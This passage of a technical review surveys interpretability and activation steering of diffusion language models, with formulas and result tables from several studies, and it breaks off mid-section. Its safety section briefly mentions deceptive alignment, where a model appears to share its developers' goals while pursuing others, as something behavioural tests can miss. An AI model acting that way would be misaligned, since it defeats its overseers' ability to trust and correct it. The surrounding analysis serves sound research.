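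The detector did not transfer well between sets of questions. When trained on one set and tested on another, it scored between 0.49 and 0.62 on LLaDA, which suggests that much of what it learns is specific to one kind of question. It was more accurate at locating the false words inside an answer, scoring 0.87 and 0.85 on two sets of factual questions, but a single-step graph again came close, at 0.84 and 0.83.

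### Dictionaries for masked and visible positions

SAEs don't require the researcher to choose a property in advance. Wang and colleagues trained them on Dream and LLaDA at six depths, with 150 million tokens per model. They masked each training text at a random rate and collected activations for each SAE from either masked or visible positions. SAEs trained on masked positions learn features of the model's predictions for those positions, while SAEs trained on visible positions learn how the model represents words it has been given. A single SAE for both might use many of its features to distinguish masks from words.

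They measured the quality of the reconstructions with this formula:

explained variance = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h‖²

This version doesn't subtract the mean activation, which inflates the score. If the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), an SAE that always returns (10, 0) scores 0.99 but captures none of the difference between them. A high value is therefore hard to interpret if the activations share a large constant part.

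The other test measured how the loss on masked words changes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. In autoregressive models the loss nearly always rises, because the reconstruction discards information. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, the loss fell when the SAE could use only a few features at a time. The change shrank towards zero as Wang and colleagues allowed more features and the reconstruction improved.

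So the benefit comes from what the SAE leaves out, and nobody has established what that is. The SAE may remove noise by reducing the activation to a few common patterns. Early in the network, a masked position has little content of its own, and part of its activation may reflect which neighbours happened to be masked.

The gain may also be concentrated in nearly finished texts. The training loss divides by the masking rate, so a text with three masks counts as much as one with a hundred, and Dream's odd behaviour at visible positions near the end of denoising suggests that it handles nearly finished texts poorly. Measuring the loss change separately for each masking rate would test this. Replacing the SAE with a cruder filter, such as one that keeps only the largest principal components, would also test it.

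If an SAE copied the activations perfectly, the loss would stay the same. A lower loss, whatever the cause, therefore shows that the SAE has departed from the model, just as a higher loss would, and is not a sign that the SAE is more faithful.

### What the features respond to

Wang and colleagues labelled the features by automated interpretation, as Shabalin and colleagues did for Flux. Here GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and then had to predict from each one which of a new set of passages would activate the feature. The score is the share of passages it got right. Their published examples each use 14 passages:

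| Description of the feature | Passages that activated it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The letters "ht", as in HTS | 4 | 1.00 |
| The Internet of Things | 4 | 0.93 |
| Single-letter variables in mathematical formulas | 4 | 0.71 |
| The letter "e" | 4 | 0.29 |

With four active passages out of 14, a judge that always answered "none" would be right on the other ten and score 0.71, matching the score for the feature about variables. A score around 0.7 is therefore almost uninformative without the share of active passages. The first two labels are convincing and the last is clearly wrong.

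Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to label features that differed between sports and business news. They multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output matrix and listed the words it raised most. They describe the features as coherent, which is true of the best ones. One MDLM feature raised "midfield", "winger" and "Championship", and one in Dream raised "team", "players" and "game". Others were less clear, such as the strongest sports feature in LLaDA, which raised "Para", "events" and a Chinese word for "increment".

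They also tested whether features keep their meaning as the masks disappear. They split the data into five noise levels and measured how well each feature separated two classes of text at each level. In the middle-depth layers of MDLM, the typical feature's separation varied by 14 to 22 per cent across the levels, although they state an upper limit of 15 per cent. Some features changed far more. One sentiment feature had a separation of 0.007 on nearly complete text and 0.170 on almost fully masked text. About three quarters of the topic features became weaker as the share of masks rose. A single dictionary can therefore cover all of denoising, but a label written from complete texts may not fit what a feature does at the start of the process.

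### Following the decoding order

Wang and colleagues also used the features to compare sampling orders on Dream, which solved far fewer mathematics problems when it filled positions at random than when it filled the most certain ones first. For each position, they measured how much the strongest features at one step overlapped with those at the next, with the formula Kong and colleagues used for circuit edges. They averaged this overlap separately for positions still masked and positions already filled.

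With the random order, the features changed little throughout. With the two orders based on certainty, the features at masked positions changed a lot early on and then settled. With these orders, the features in deep layers also kept changing after a word was in place, probably because later words still affect it through Dream's full attention.

Wang and colleagues suggest that such patterns could help in designing better sampling orders. Their evidence comes from three orders, one model and one type of problem, and the direction of cause is unclear, because a random order may produce text so poor that the features have little to respond to. The strongest feature at each position was also mostly stable under all three orders, so the differences are mostly in the weaker features.

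### Reusing an SAE after instruction tuning

Developers usually release a base model and then a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training new SAEs for each version takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues inserted SAEs trained on the base version of Dream into the instruction-tuned version. At five of the six depths, these base SAEs changed the loss almost exactly as much as SAEs trained on the tuned model. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the tuned model's own SAE did, especially on text the tuned model had written in reply to instructions.

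This saves work for anyone who monitors the middle layers, although equal loss doesn't guarantee that each feature still means the same thing. The exception, layer 27, is inconvenient because the steering scores for Dream were also highest there. Instruction tuning seems to change the model most in the layer where features most directly influence the words it writes.

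## Can a diffusion language model be steered, and at which steps?

Activation steering can change broad properties of the text a diffusion language model generates, such as its topic or sentiment, but it has not made generated code more correct. How well steering works also depends on which denoising steps researchers apply it to.

### Steering at every step

Wang and colleagues tested how well their repeated injection of SAE features steers Dream and LLaDA. They multiplied a feature's direction by a strength α and a scale that depends on the sample. They gave the models neutral openings such as "Findings show that", generated 30 tokens in 30 steps with and without steering, and computed a score:

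P = (perplexity before − perplexity after) / perplexity before

S = C + 0.3 · P

C is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept, with a maximum of about 1. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so fluent text usually has low perplexity. If C is 0.30 and steering raises perplexity from 20 to 30, P is −0.5 and S is 0.15.

They ran the same test on Qwen2.5-7B, the autoregressive model that Dream was converted from. Dream has two SAEs at each layer, one trained on masked positions and one on visible positions, and the table gives the better of the two.

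| Layer | C, Qwen | C, Dream | S, Qwen | S, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

The large gap at layer 27 overstates Dream's advantage, because steering Qwen there had almost no effect. At each model's best layer, Dream scores 0.38 and Qwen scores 0.15. Up to layer 14, steering strengthened the concept about equally in both models.

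The perplexity term also needs care, because repetitive text has low perplexity too. Dream's 18 per cent fall in perplexity at layer 27 may therefore not be a gain in fluency. Zhou and colleagues found that strong steering made LLaDA repeat itself and lowered its perplexity, so they stopped using the measure for that model. S also has no lower limit. LLaMA-3-8B scored −2.29 at layer 1 with a C of 0.08, which means its perplexity rose to almost nine times its original value.

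Repeated injection makes the comparison between Dream and Qwen unequal, though less than their counts of 900 and 30 additions suggest. Both models choose each word in one steered pass, with the surrounding text steered too. Dream gets more exposure to steering because the positions to the right are also steered and because steered text is repeatedly fed back as input.

In these examples, steering had a weaker effect with more denoising steps. With 10 steps, steering with a feature for limits and bounds made Dream repeat "lower threshold" and "upper cutoff" within one sentence. With 50 steps, Dream mentioned an upper limit once.

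A more serious problem is the steering strength, α. Wang and colleagues say they swept the same range of α for both kinds of model, but their detailed settings list α = 2 for Qwen and mostly α = 3 for Dream. They also did not include a control that matched the total amount of injection. A fairer test would tune α separately for each model and compare concept scores at equal fluency.

### Steering towards a reference text

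A fixed vector pushes equally hard whether or not the text already has the desired property. Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, instead compute the push from an example text. To make a model write something positive, they supply a positive passage as the reference and do the following at each step:

1. Mask the reference at random until it has the same share of masks as the text under construction.
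2. Run the model on both texts.
3. At selected layers, average each text's activations over a sliding window of about six tokens.
4. Add a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations of the new text: h_new ← h_new + α · (avg(h_ref) − avg(h_new))

Suppose the activations have an average component of 5 along some direction in the reference and 1 in the new text. With α = 0.7, the method adds 2.8. If the new text's average reaches 4 by a later step, the method adds only 0.7. The averaging is meant to keep general properties and blur individual words.

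On LLaDA, Avrahami and Nachmani steered layers 20 and 25 at all 50 steps and generated 50 tokens. At the highest strength, a classifier judged 100 per cent of the texts positive, against 69.4 per cent for the best of three methods that sample several candidate texts and keep or resample the better ones. On the much smaller model MDLM, the figures were 65.2 and 37.4 per cent. The baselines had the advantage of twice as much computation on LLaDA, but the comparison didn't include a fixed steering vector, so it doesn't show that the reference works better than ordinary activation steering.

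The method can also reduce toxicity. On 791 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, it lowered the share of LLaDA's continuations that were toxic from 40.9 to 8.0 per cent, using a pool of only 20 harmless references. Generating four continuations and picking the best one lowered the share to 13.2 per cent.

Avrahami and Nachmani then damaged the reference to find out what the method transfers:

| Reference for positive sentiment | Texts judged positive | Fluency (1–5) |
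|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.3% | 4.2 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 10 words | 96.0% | 3.7 |
| All words shuffled | 61.3% | 2.2 |
| Turns negative halfway | 46.7% | 3.9 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 37.3% | 3.4 |

They conclude that the method uses meaning in context, not just a collection of words. The drop from 97.3 to 61.3 per cent only partly supports this. In their main experiment, about 28 per cent of unsteered texts scored above 0.6 for positive sentiment, so even a scrambled reference seems to have a considerable effect.

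Longer texts were harder to steer. To steer 512-token texts with a reference of about 60 tokens, Avrahami and Nachmani stretched the reference's signal over the whole text and varied its strength in waves. In a test on MDLM, varying the strength instead of keeping it constant lowered perplexity from 142 to 82, but it also lowered the share of positive texts from 72 to 50 per cent.

They also tested steering restricted to different stages of denoising. On LLaDA, steering toward positive sentiment worked at every stage, but the effect was clearly stronger early than late.

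### When topic and sentiment form

Zhou and colleagues measured when attributes appear during denoising, so that they could steer at those steps. They studied four models (MDLM, SEDD, LLaDA and Dream) and three attributes: topic (sports or business), sentiment, and formality. For each attribute, they ran labelled texts through the model and picked the SAE features that best separated the two classes. They then generated new texts, kept those that clearly had the attribute, and recorded how the features grew during denoising.

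They divided denoising into eight equal blocks and computed each block's share of the total growth:

f_b = max(0, growth in block b) / Σ max(0, growth in each block)

On MDLM, the topic features reached half of their total growth after 22 steps (2 per cent of the process), while the sentiment features took 232 steps (23 per cent). If the sampler fills positions at an even rate, only about one position in fifty is filled when the topic features reach that halfway point.

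The other models don't follow the same order:

| Model | When the features grew, at the deepest layer studied |
|---|---|
| MDLM | 71% of topic growth in the first block; sentiment later |
| SEDD | 75% of topic growth in the first block |
| LLaDA | About 72% of sentiment growth in the first block; 27–35% for topic and style |
| Dream | All growth in the last two blocks, for every attribute |

Sentiment appears early in LLaDA, which agrees with the steering result Avrahami and Nachmani got on the same model with a different method. Zhou and colleagues attribute Dream's late growth to its conversion from an autoregressive model, but Dream is the only one of the four models that was converted, so they can't separate the effect of conversion from other differences.

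They say that an attribute "commits" when its features grow. But growth in activations doesn't show that the attribute is fixed afterwards, or that steering has the most effect at that moment. An attribute could be easiest to influence before its features become strong. To find out, researchers would have to steer at one block at a time and compare the results with the growth curve.

### The best schedule in theory

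To see how much the choice of steps could matter, Zhou and colleagues analyse an idealised problem. Steering at step t with strength αₜ shifts the attribute by sₜαₜ, where sₜ is how sensitive the attribute is at that step. It also damages the text by ½cₜαₜ², where cₜ is the cost at that step. The question is how to reach a total shift E with the least damage:

minimise ½ Σ cₜαₜ², subject to Σ sₜαₜ ≥ E

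At the best solution, one more unit of shift costs the same at every step that is steered. This gives

αₜ ∝ sₜ / cₜ

so the steering should be strongest where the attribute is sensitive and damage is cheap. For a damage budget B, this schedule achieves a shift of √(2B · Σ sₜ²/cₜ). A uniform schedule has the strength √(2B / Σ cₜ) at every step and achieves that strength times Σ sₜ. Dividing the first shift by the second gives the theorem:

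ρ = √((Σ sₜ²/cₜ) · (Σ cₜ)) / Σ sₜ

Suppose there are ten steps, each with a cost of 1, and a budget of 5, which allows a uniform strength of 1. Sensitive steps have s = 1 and the others have s = 0.

| Sensitive steps | Shift, uniform schedule | Strength at each sensitive step, best schedule | Shift, best schedule | Gain ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | √10 = 3.16 | 3.16 | √10 = 3.16 |
| 2 | 2 | √5 = 2.24 | 4.47 | √5 = 2.24 |
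| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

When only one step is sensitive, the uniform schedule applies nine tenths of its steering at steps where it produces no shift. The best schedule therefore produces about 3.2 times the shift with the same damage, or the same shift with a tenth of the damage.

The theorem relies on approximations for small strengths, but concentrating the budget on the sensitive step makes the strength there large. A vector that does moderate damage at strength 1 may produce nonsense at 3.16. The sum also treats the gains at different steps as independent, but text the model writes early becomes input for later steps.

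### The adaptive schedule in practice

Nobody can observe sₜ and cₜ directly, so Zhou and colleagues use the growth of the features in their place. The weight of block b is its share of the growth divided by the largest share:

w_b = f_b / max f

If the first of eight blocks has 71 per cent of the growth and the other seven share the rest equally, the first block gets a weight of 1 and each of the others gets about 0.06. Steering is therefore at full strength for the first eighth of denoising and very weak after that.

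Zhou and colleagues steer with the 20 SAE features that best separate the two classes. They change each feature by α times the difference between its average activations in the two classes, then decode only this change and add it to the original activation, without adding the SAE's reconstruction error. With a fixed strength and one attribute, this amounts to adding a single vector, a difference of means restricted to 20 features, so the ordinary difference of means is the natural baseline.

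The table gives averages over the three attributes, each steered alone. Control is a classifier's confidence, in per cent, that the text has the target attribute. A language model rated fluency on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Control: unsteered | Uniform | Adaptive | Difference of means | Fluency: unsteered | Uniform | Adaptive | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 69.9 | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 | 1.34 |
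| SEDD | 33.4 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 97.1 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.12 |
| LLaDA | 35.1 | 95.0 | 84.8 | 52.8 | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 | 3.41 |
| Dream | 30.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 95.5 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 | 2.96 |

The adaptive schedule helped most clearly on MDLM, where it kept the same control as uniform steering and lowered perplexity from 86.3 to 59.7. On SEDD and LLaDA it improved fluency but lost about ten points of control. On Dream, the plain difference of means damaged the text far less than either SAE method and lost only a few points of control, but it failed on LLaDA, so no method was best on every model. The table doesn't include difference of means with an adaptive schedule. That comparison would show whether the gain comes from the features or from the timing.

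Zhou and colleagues also found that, at equal control, the adaptive schedule had better quality than the uniform one in 82.2 per cent of comparisons. At equal α, it had better quality in 97.5 per cent, but this is almost guaranteed because its weights never exceed 1, so it injects less. At equal quality, the adaptive schedule had higher control in only 46.7 per cent of cases, perhaps because both schedules often reached the same maximum.

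A simpler schedule steers at constant strength within an interval, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did with guidance for images. It did worse than the adaptive schedule in 71.5 per cent of comparisons at equal control, so timing seems to matter beyond when steering starts and stops.

The adaptive schedule also needed less tuning. When Zhou and colleagues used one α per model for all seven tasks instead of the best setting for each task, average control fell by 0.2 to 1.2 points with the adaptive schedule and by 1.4 to 9.2 points with uniform steering.

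Steering several attributes at once with the same α oversteers topic and understeers sentiment, because topic features separate their classes two to three times as strongly as sentiment features. Zhou and colleagues correct this by scaling each attribute by the strength it needs on its own. If topic needs α = 2 to reach a threshold and sentiment needs 5, they scale the topic vector by 0.4. On MDLM, the adaptive schedule also reduced the largest unintended change in other attributes from 57 points with uniform steering to 33.

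The theorem predicts that attributes with more concentrated growth gain more from the adaptive schedule. On each of MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, the gains for the three attributes followed the predicted order. Three items fall into the right order by chance one time in six, so a match on one model is weak evidence, but matches on all three are harder to attribute to chance.

Dream is again the exception. The order matched only partly, and all four cases in which the adaptive schedule failed to improve quality over the second-best SAE method were on Dream. When Zhou and colleagues steered several attributes together, Dream's fluency fell from 3.75 to 1.34 with the adaptive schedule and 1.69 with the uniform one, both below their limit of half the unsteered fluency. If Dream's text is easiest to influence before its features grow, a schedule based on growth would steer too late, which would explain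 these failures, but the experiments don't test this.

### Choosing which words to keep

*Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) leaves the activations alone and instead controls the text through the sampler's choice of which proposed words to keep.

They need a target score for a text, such as a classifier's probability that it is negative. At each step they fill all the masks with the model's current guesses, delete one guessed word at a time, and record how much the score falls. A large fall means that the word supports the target. After rescaling these falls to between 0 and 1, they rank the positions by

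rank score = λ · confidence + (1 − λ) · contribution to the target

and keep the top word. With λ = 0.75, a word with a confidence of 0.9 and a contribution of 0.1 scores 0.70. A word with a confidence of 0.8 and a contribution of 0.9 scores 0.83, so the sampler keeps it first. With λ = 1, the method is the same as ordinary sampling by confidence.

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raised the average score for negative sentiment from 0.35 to 0.63 on LLaDA and from 0.30 to 0.71 on Dream, with the same number of denoising steps. Dream's perplexity rose only from 7.0 to 8.0. On Dream, lowering λ also added to the effect of activation steering, raising the score with difference-of-means steering from 0.44 to 0.80.

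The sampler optimises the same classifier that scores the result, so high scores could come from tricks that work only on that classifier. Aigueperse and colleagues checked this by rescoring the sentiment texts with an independent classifier, and the settings ranked in the same order. Choosing at random which words to keep first raised perplexity much more and changed sentiment far less.

A second control varies how many words the sampler keeps per step, from one to three, depending on the model's confidence and how well the provisional text meets the target. Aigueperse and colleagues compared it with a random schedule that used the same average number of steps. The adaptive version was better on at least one of target score and perplexity in all fifteen settings. This is a lenient test, and most of the results they show are trade-offs.

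The ranking needs many classifier calls, which made generation 49 per cent slower in one benchmark, while the second control made it 8.5 per cent slower. Aigueperse and colleagues tested activation steering at only one strength, so they don't show whether stronger steering would have achieved the same result with less computation.

These results make steering studies harder to compare. Two groups could add the same vector to the same model and get different amounts of control because their samplers finalize words in a different order.

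### Concepts built into the model

The methods described so far look for directions in a model after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, train a model to use named directions from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, is a diffusion language model that writes in blocks. It fills in the words within a block in parallel, but earlier blocks receive no information from later ones.

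To get the names, Madsen and colleagues built a library of over 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents, then trained an annotator that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. A concept layer sits between the transformer and the output layer. It represents the final activation as a sum of known concepts plus other components for what the concepts don't cover. Because the output layer is linear, each word's score is a sum as well:

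score of word y = Σ aₖ · (eₖ · W_y) + contribution of the rest

Here aₖ is the strength of concept k, eₖ is its direction, and W_y is the output layer's vector for the word. Suppose the score of "loan" is 2.0, with 1.5 from a finance concept, −0.2 from a sports concept and 0.7 from the rest. Setting the finance concept to zero lowers the score to exactly 0.5.

The sum is exact only for this last stage. It doesn't explain why the transformer made the finance concept strong, and the "rest" can still hold unnamed information. During denoising, a changed word also becomes input for the next step, so subtraction no longer gives an edit's effect on the finished text. Editing a built-in concept therefore needs the same tests of control and fluency as any other steering method.

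The concept layer makes up 4 per cent of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues report that the loss in performance stayed about constant as they increased computation a thousandfold, and that interpretability improved on their measures. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The developers produced these figures and chose both the measures and the comparison models.

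### Reading correctness without producing it

Topic and sentiment suit steering because a whole text can shift towards them in many ways. Code correctness is a different kind of property. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diffusion models represent the correctness of their own code and whether steering can improve it.

They had six models write several programs for each problem, ran the programs on unit tests, and kept the problems with both passing and failing attempts. The probe was the difference between the mean activations of passing and failing programs, with activations averaged over the reply. They scored it by AUROC, comparing only programs written for the same problem. The best layers reached about 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model.

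The probe might have picked up style instead of correctness. Miglani and colleagues therefore made small changes to programs, such as replacing < with <=, that could break them without changing their style. On these programs, the probe still had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.69 for the model DiffuCoder.

The probe added little to the model's own output probabilities. On DiffuCoder it scored 0.842. A confidence measure based on how spread out the word probabilities are scored 0.838 according to the paper's text, which gives 0.798 for a second measure, but the table seems to list 0.798 for the first. The probe's lead is small either way, and it comes from 95 programs for 19 problems. Miglani and colleagues also picked the best layer on the same data they used for the score, which favours the probe. On the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-Coder, the model's confidence did better than the probe, at 0.703 against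 0.677.

Steering with the probe's direction did not help. DiffuCoder's pass rate was 0.433 without steering and 0.429 on average with ten random directions. It fell to 0.388 when Miglani and colleagues pushed towards "passing" and to 0.298 when they pushed towards "failing". In a follow-up on 30 tasks, they added a vector 0.4 times as long as the typical activation at each of 32 steps:

| Intervention on DiffuCoder | Programs that passed | Programs that compiled |
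|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Towards passing, all positions | 14 | 24 |
| Towards passing, masked positions only | 15 | 25 |
| Towards failing, all positions | 5 | 16 |
| Random direction, all positions | 15 | 22 |
| Direction trained to favour reference solutions, all positions | 5 | 9 |

With 30 tasks, a difference of one or two programs could be chance, so the study can't rule out a small benefit, and another strength or schedule might do better. But the damage from steering towards failure is too large to be chance, and a random vector of the same length did little harm. The direction evidently affects the code, though in these tests it only made the code worse.

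Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict on whether code is correct is too coarse to repair a program. One program may need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm, and a single average direction can't supply both. Their noise experiment is consistent with this: random noise in the activations made the probe less accurate but left the pass rate fairly stable, so the model can write working code even when the probe's signal is degraded.

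They also note that other researchers have steered whether masked diffusion models refuse requests. Like topic and sentiment, refusal is a property that many replies share.

The token ranking of Aigueperse and colleagues can handle targets that differ from one text to the next, because it computes a new score for every provisional text. On LLaDA, it raised the average probability that a summary follows from its source dialogue from 0.31 to 0.54 without using a steering direction. A correctness probe could supply the score for code, but on DiffuCoder the probe is barely better than the model's own confidence, which the sampler already uses to rank tokens.

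## Does steering that can be seen in an image overstate what interpretability offers safety?

Most of the evidence that researchers can steer image models consists of pictures in which the intended change is easy to see. Many interpretability researchers have a larger aim, which is to detect and control dangerous behaviour in AI systems, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Visible success with images may make their tools look more useful for that aim than they are. The argument has four premises:

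1. Anyone can check at a glance whether a concept appeared in an image.
2. People forgive small errors in images, such as a slightly different background.
3. Researchers choose concepts that have a name and a look, such as age or hair in Concept Sliders.
4. Safety depends on properties that nobody can see in a single output, such as deception, rare behaviour or the absence of a capability.

If all four hold, success in steering images is weak evidence that the same tools would help with safety. The studies below test only parts of this argument, so the question remains open.

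The fourth premise has clear support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that tests of behaviour can miss deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model produces a dangerous output once in 10,000 times, a researcher who looks at 100 outputs has a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. Proving that a model can't do something is harder still, because no number of pictures without dogs proves that a model can't draw one.

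The evidence for the second premise depends on the test. The benchmark for removing concepts with SAEs counted a removal as successful even when the image was ruined. In code, one wrong character can break a program, and steering diffusion models towards correct code did not reliably improve results.

Even so, a tool that controls visible concepts might control hidden ones equally well, so visible steering doesn't necessarily overstate what interpretability offers safety. The best evidence comes from text models, where researchers have compared steering with strong alternatives on many concepts at once.

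### Steering 500 concepts in text

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to include a concept in its output. It uses two autoregressive models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. The 500 concepts for each layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, come from the published labels of SAE features. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of them without the concept.

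For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A second language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A 0 on any of the three criteria makes the overall score 0, so a method can't succeed by repeating "bridge" in every sentence. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five instructions, and reported the score on five others. The table gives averages over the four layers.

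| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking for the concept in the prompt steered far better than any other method. The SAE features did worse than a difference of means. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any other method but steered worse than the SAE features. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

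The scores are low because the tests cover hundreds of concepts and penalise incoherent answers. Hidden properties can't be the cause, since these concepts are as easy to recognise in text as a hat is in a picture. Many of the image studies show a few example pictures and report no comparable average. Concept Sliders is an exception, because its tests included a baseline that adds a word to the prompt.

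Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE result partly to the labels, which were written by a language model and often describe single words instead of broader ideas. Researchers replying to AxBench have taken up this point.

### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many SAE features respond to something in the input without affecting the output. They distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which change what it writes. To find output features, they use the following procedure:

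1. Apply the logit lens to the feature's direction and list the 20 words that it raises most.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly.
3. Take the listed word that now ranks highest, and multiply its probability p by (1 − rank / vocabulary size).
4. Subtract the same quantity without the amplification. The result is the output score.

Features are rarely both input features and output features. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 for "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Input features dominated the first half of the layers, and output features dominated the last third.

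Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as first reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

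The filtered features scored about three times as high as those in AxBench, but the filter accounts for only part of this. Arad and colleagues got much better results than AxBench even without it. The filter also appears to drop the concepts whose features fail, while the other methods had to steer all 500 concepts. Prompting still did about twice as well as the filtered features.

This output score can only be computed over a vocabulary, so the closest equivalent for an image model is to amplify a feature and look at the resulting image, as Surkov and colleagues did.

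In a second reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with ones that people had chosen. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and matched each SAE feature to the tag it predicted best. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA result, though still below prompting.

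That comparison favours the SAE, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so the new concepts were probably easier. The result does show that SAE features can steer well when the SAE represents the concept clearly. But the method still needs labelled data, so it loses part of what made SAEs attractive.

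Jørgensen and Hansen also found that dropping the output score from their feature selection made little difference, so how best to choose features is still an open question. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the ones that steer it best.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, gives examples of feature labels that were poor guides to steering. Steering Gemma-2-9B to write JSON, a data format, with three features whose labels referred to JSON succeeded in 43.9, 25.6 and 0 per cent of cases, while a difference of means succeeded in 97.6 per cent. Two features whose labels had no obvious connection to lowercase succeeded in steering the model towards lowercase text in 91.1 and 92.2 per cent of cases. A program can check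 both properties exactly, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement.

### Interpretable features and useful features

Features with readable labels could still tend to have visible effects. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* on 90 SAEs for three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability using automated interpretation and its steering using the AxBench method.

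They then compared the SAEs in pairs. A pair agrees if the more interpretable SAE also steers better. Kendall's rank coefficient summarises the comparison:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

τ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the 4,005 pairs, it was 0.298. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

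The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token. It weakened as more features became active, and τ was −0.22 at about 520, although that value could easily be due to chance in a group of only 15 SAEs.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word when amplified. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5 per cent over selection by output score. Among these features, the correlation with interpretability disappeared. However, their outline of the method says they compared interpretability with the gain from this selection. An SAE that steers poorly at first has more to gain, so this comparison could show no correlation even if interpretable features are somewhat more useful.

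A clear description of a feature is weak evidence that the feature controls a language model's behavior. The same may be true of image models, since the features in SDXL Turbo's middle block were often easy to describe but had only subtle effects.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

Safety work often requires stopping a model from doing something wrong, which is harder than adding a concept. Two studies from 2026 tested whether an internal signal that detects an error can also correct it.

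In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions. They trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be wrong. They then computed the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers, and added it to the activation at one layer, at the position just before the answer. They tried six strengths on each model, and none of the 42 combinations corrected a single answer.

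Surprisingly, steering corrected none of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers. The model got 64 per cent of the questions right, which leaves about 180 wrong, and one would expect almost any disturbance to fix a few of those by accident. The intervention may have been too weak to change many answers. Counting the changed answers would distinguish a weak intervention from a strong one in the wrong direction. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that steering at more layers or positions might work.

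Another, simpler reason for the failure is that a direction for "this answer is wrong" doesn't contain the right answer. If a model hasn't learned which river flows through a city, making its activations more like those of a correct answer can't supply the name. Miglani and colleagues reach a similar view about code, and propose looking for representations of particular errors and repairs instead.

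The probes were also not very good at detecting errors. On the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's own confidence in its words predicted errors better, by 0.02 to 0.10 in AUROC, though the abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157. But the probes can flag a question before the model has written anything.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 descriptions of medical cases, of which 144 needed urgent attention, to the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B and to Steerling-8B, the diffusion language model with a built-in layer of named concepts. Qwen recommended urgent action in 45 per cent of the urgent cases, while a linear probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The model therefore seems to have often had the information it needed.

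They then tried to correct the missed cases by changing the activations:

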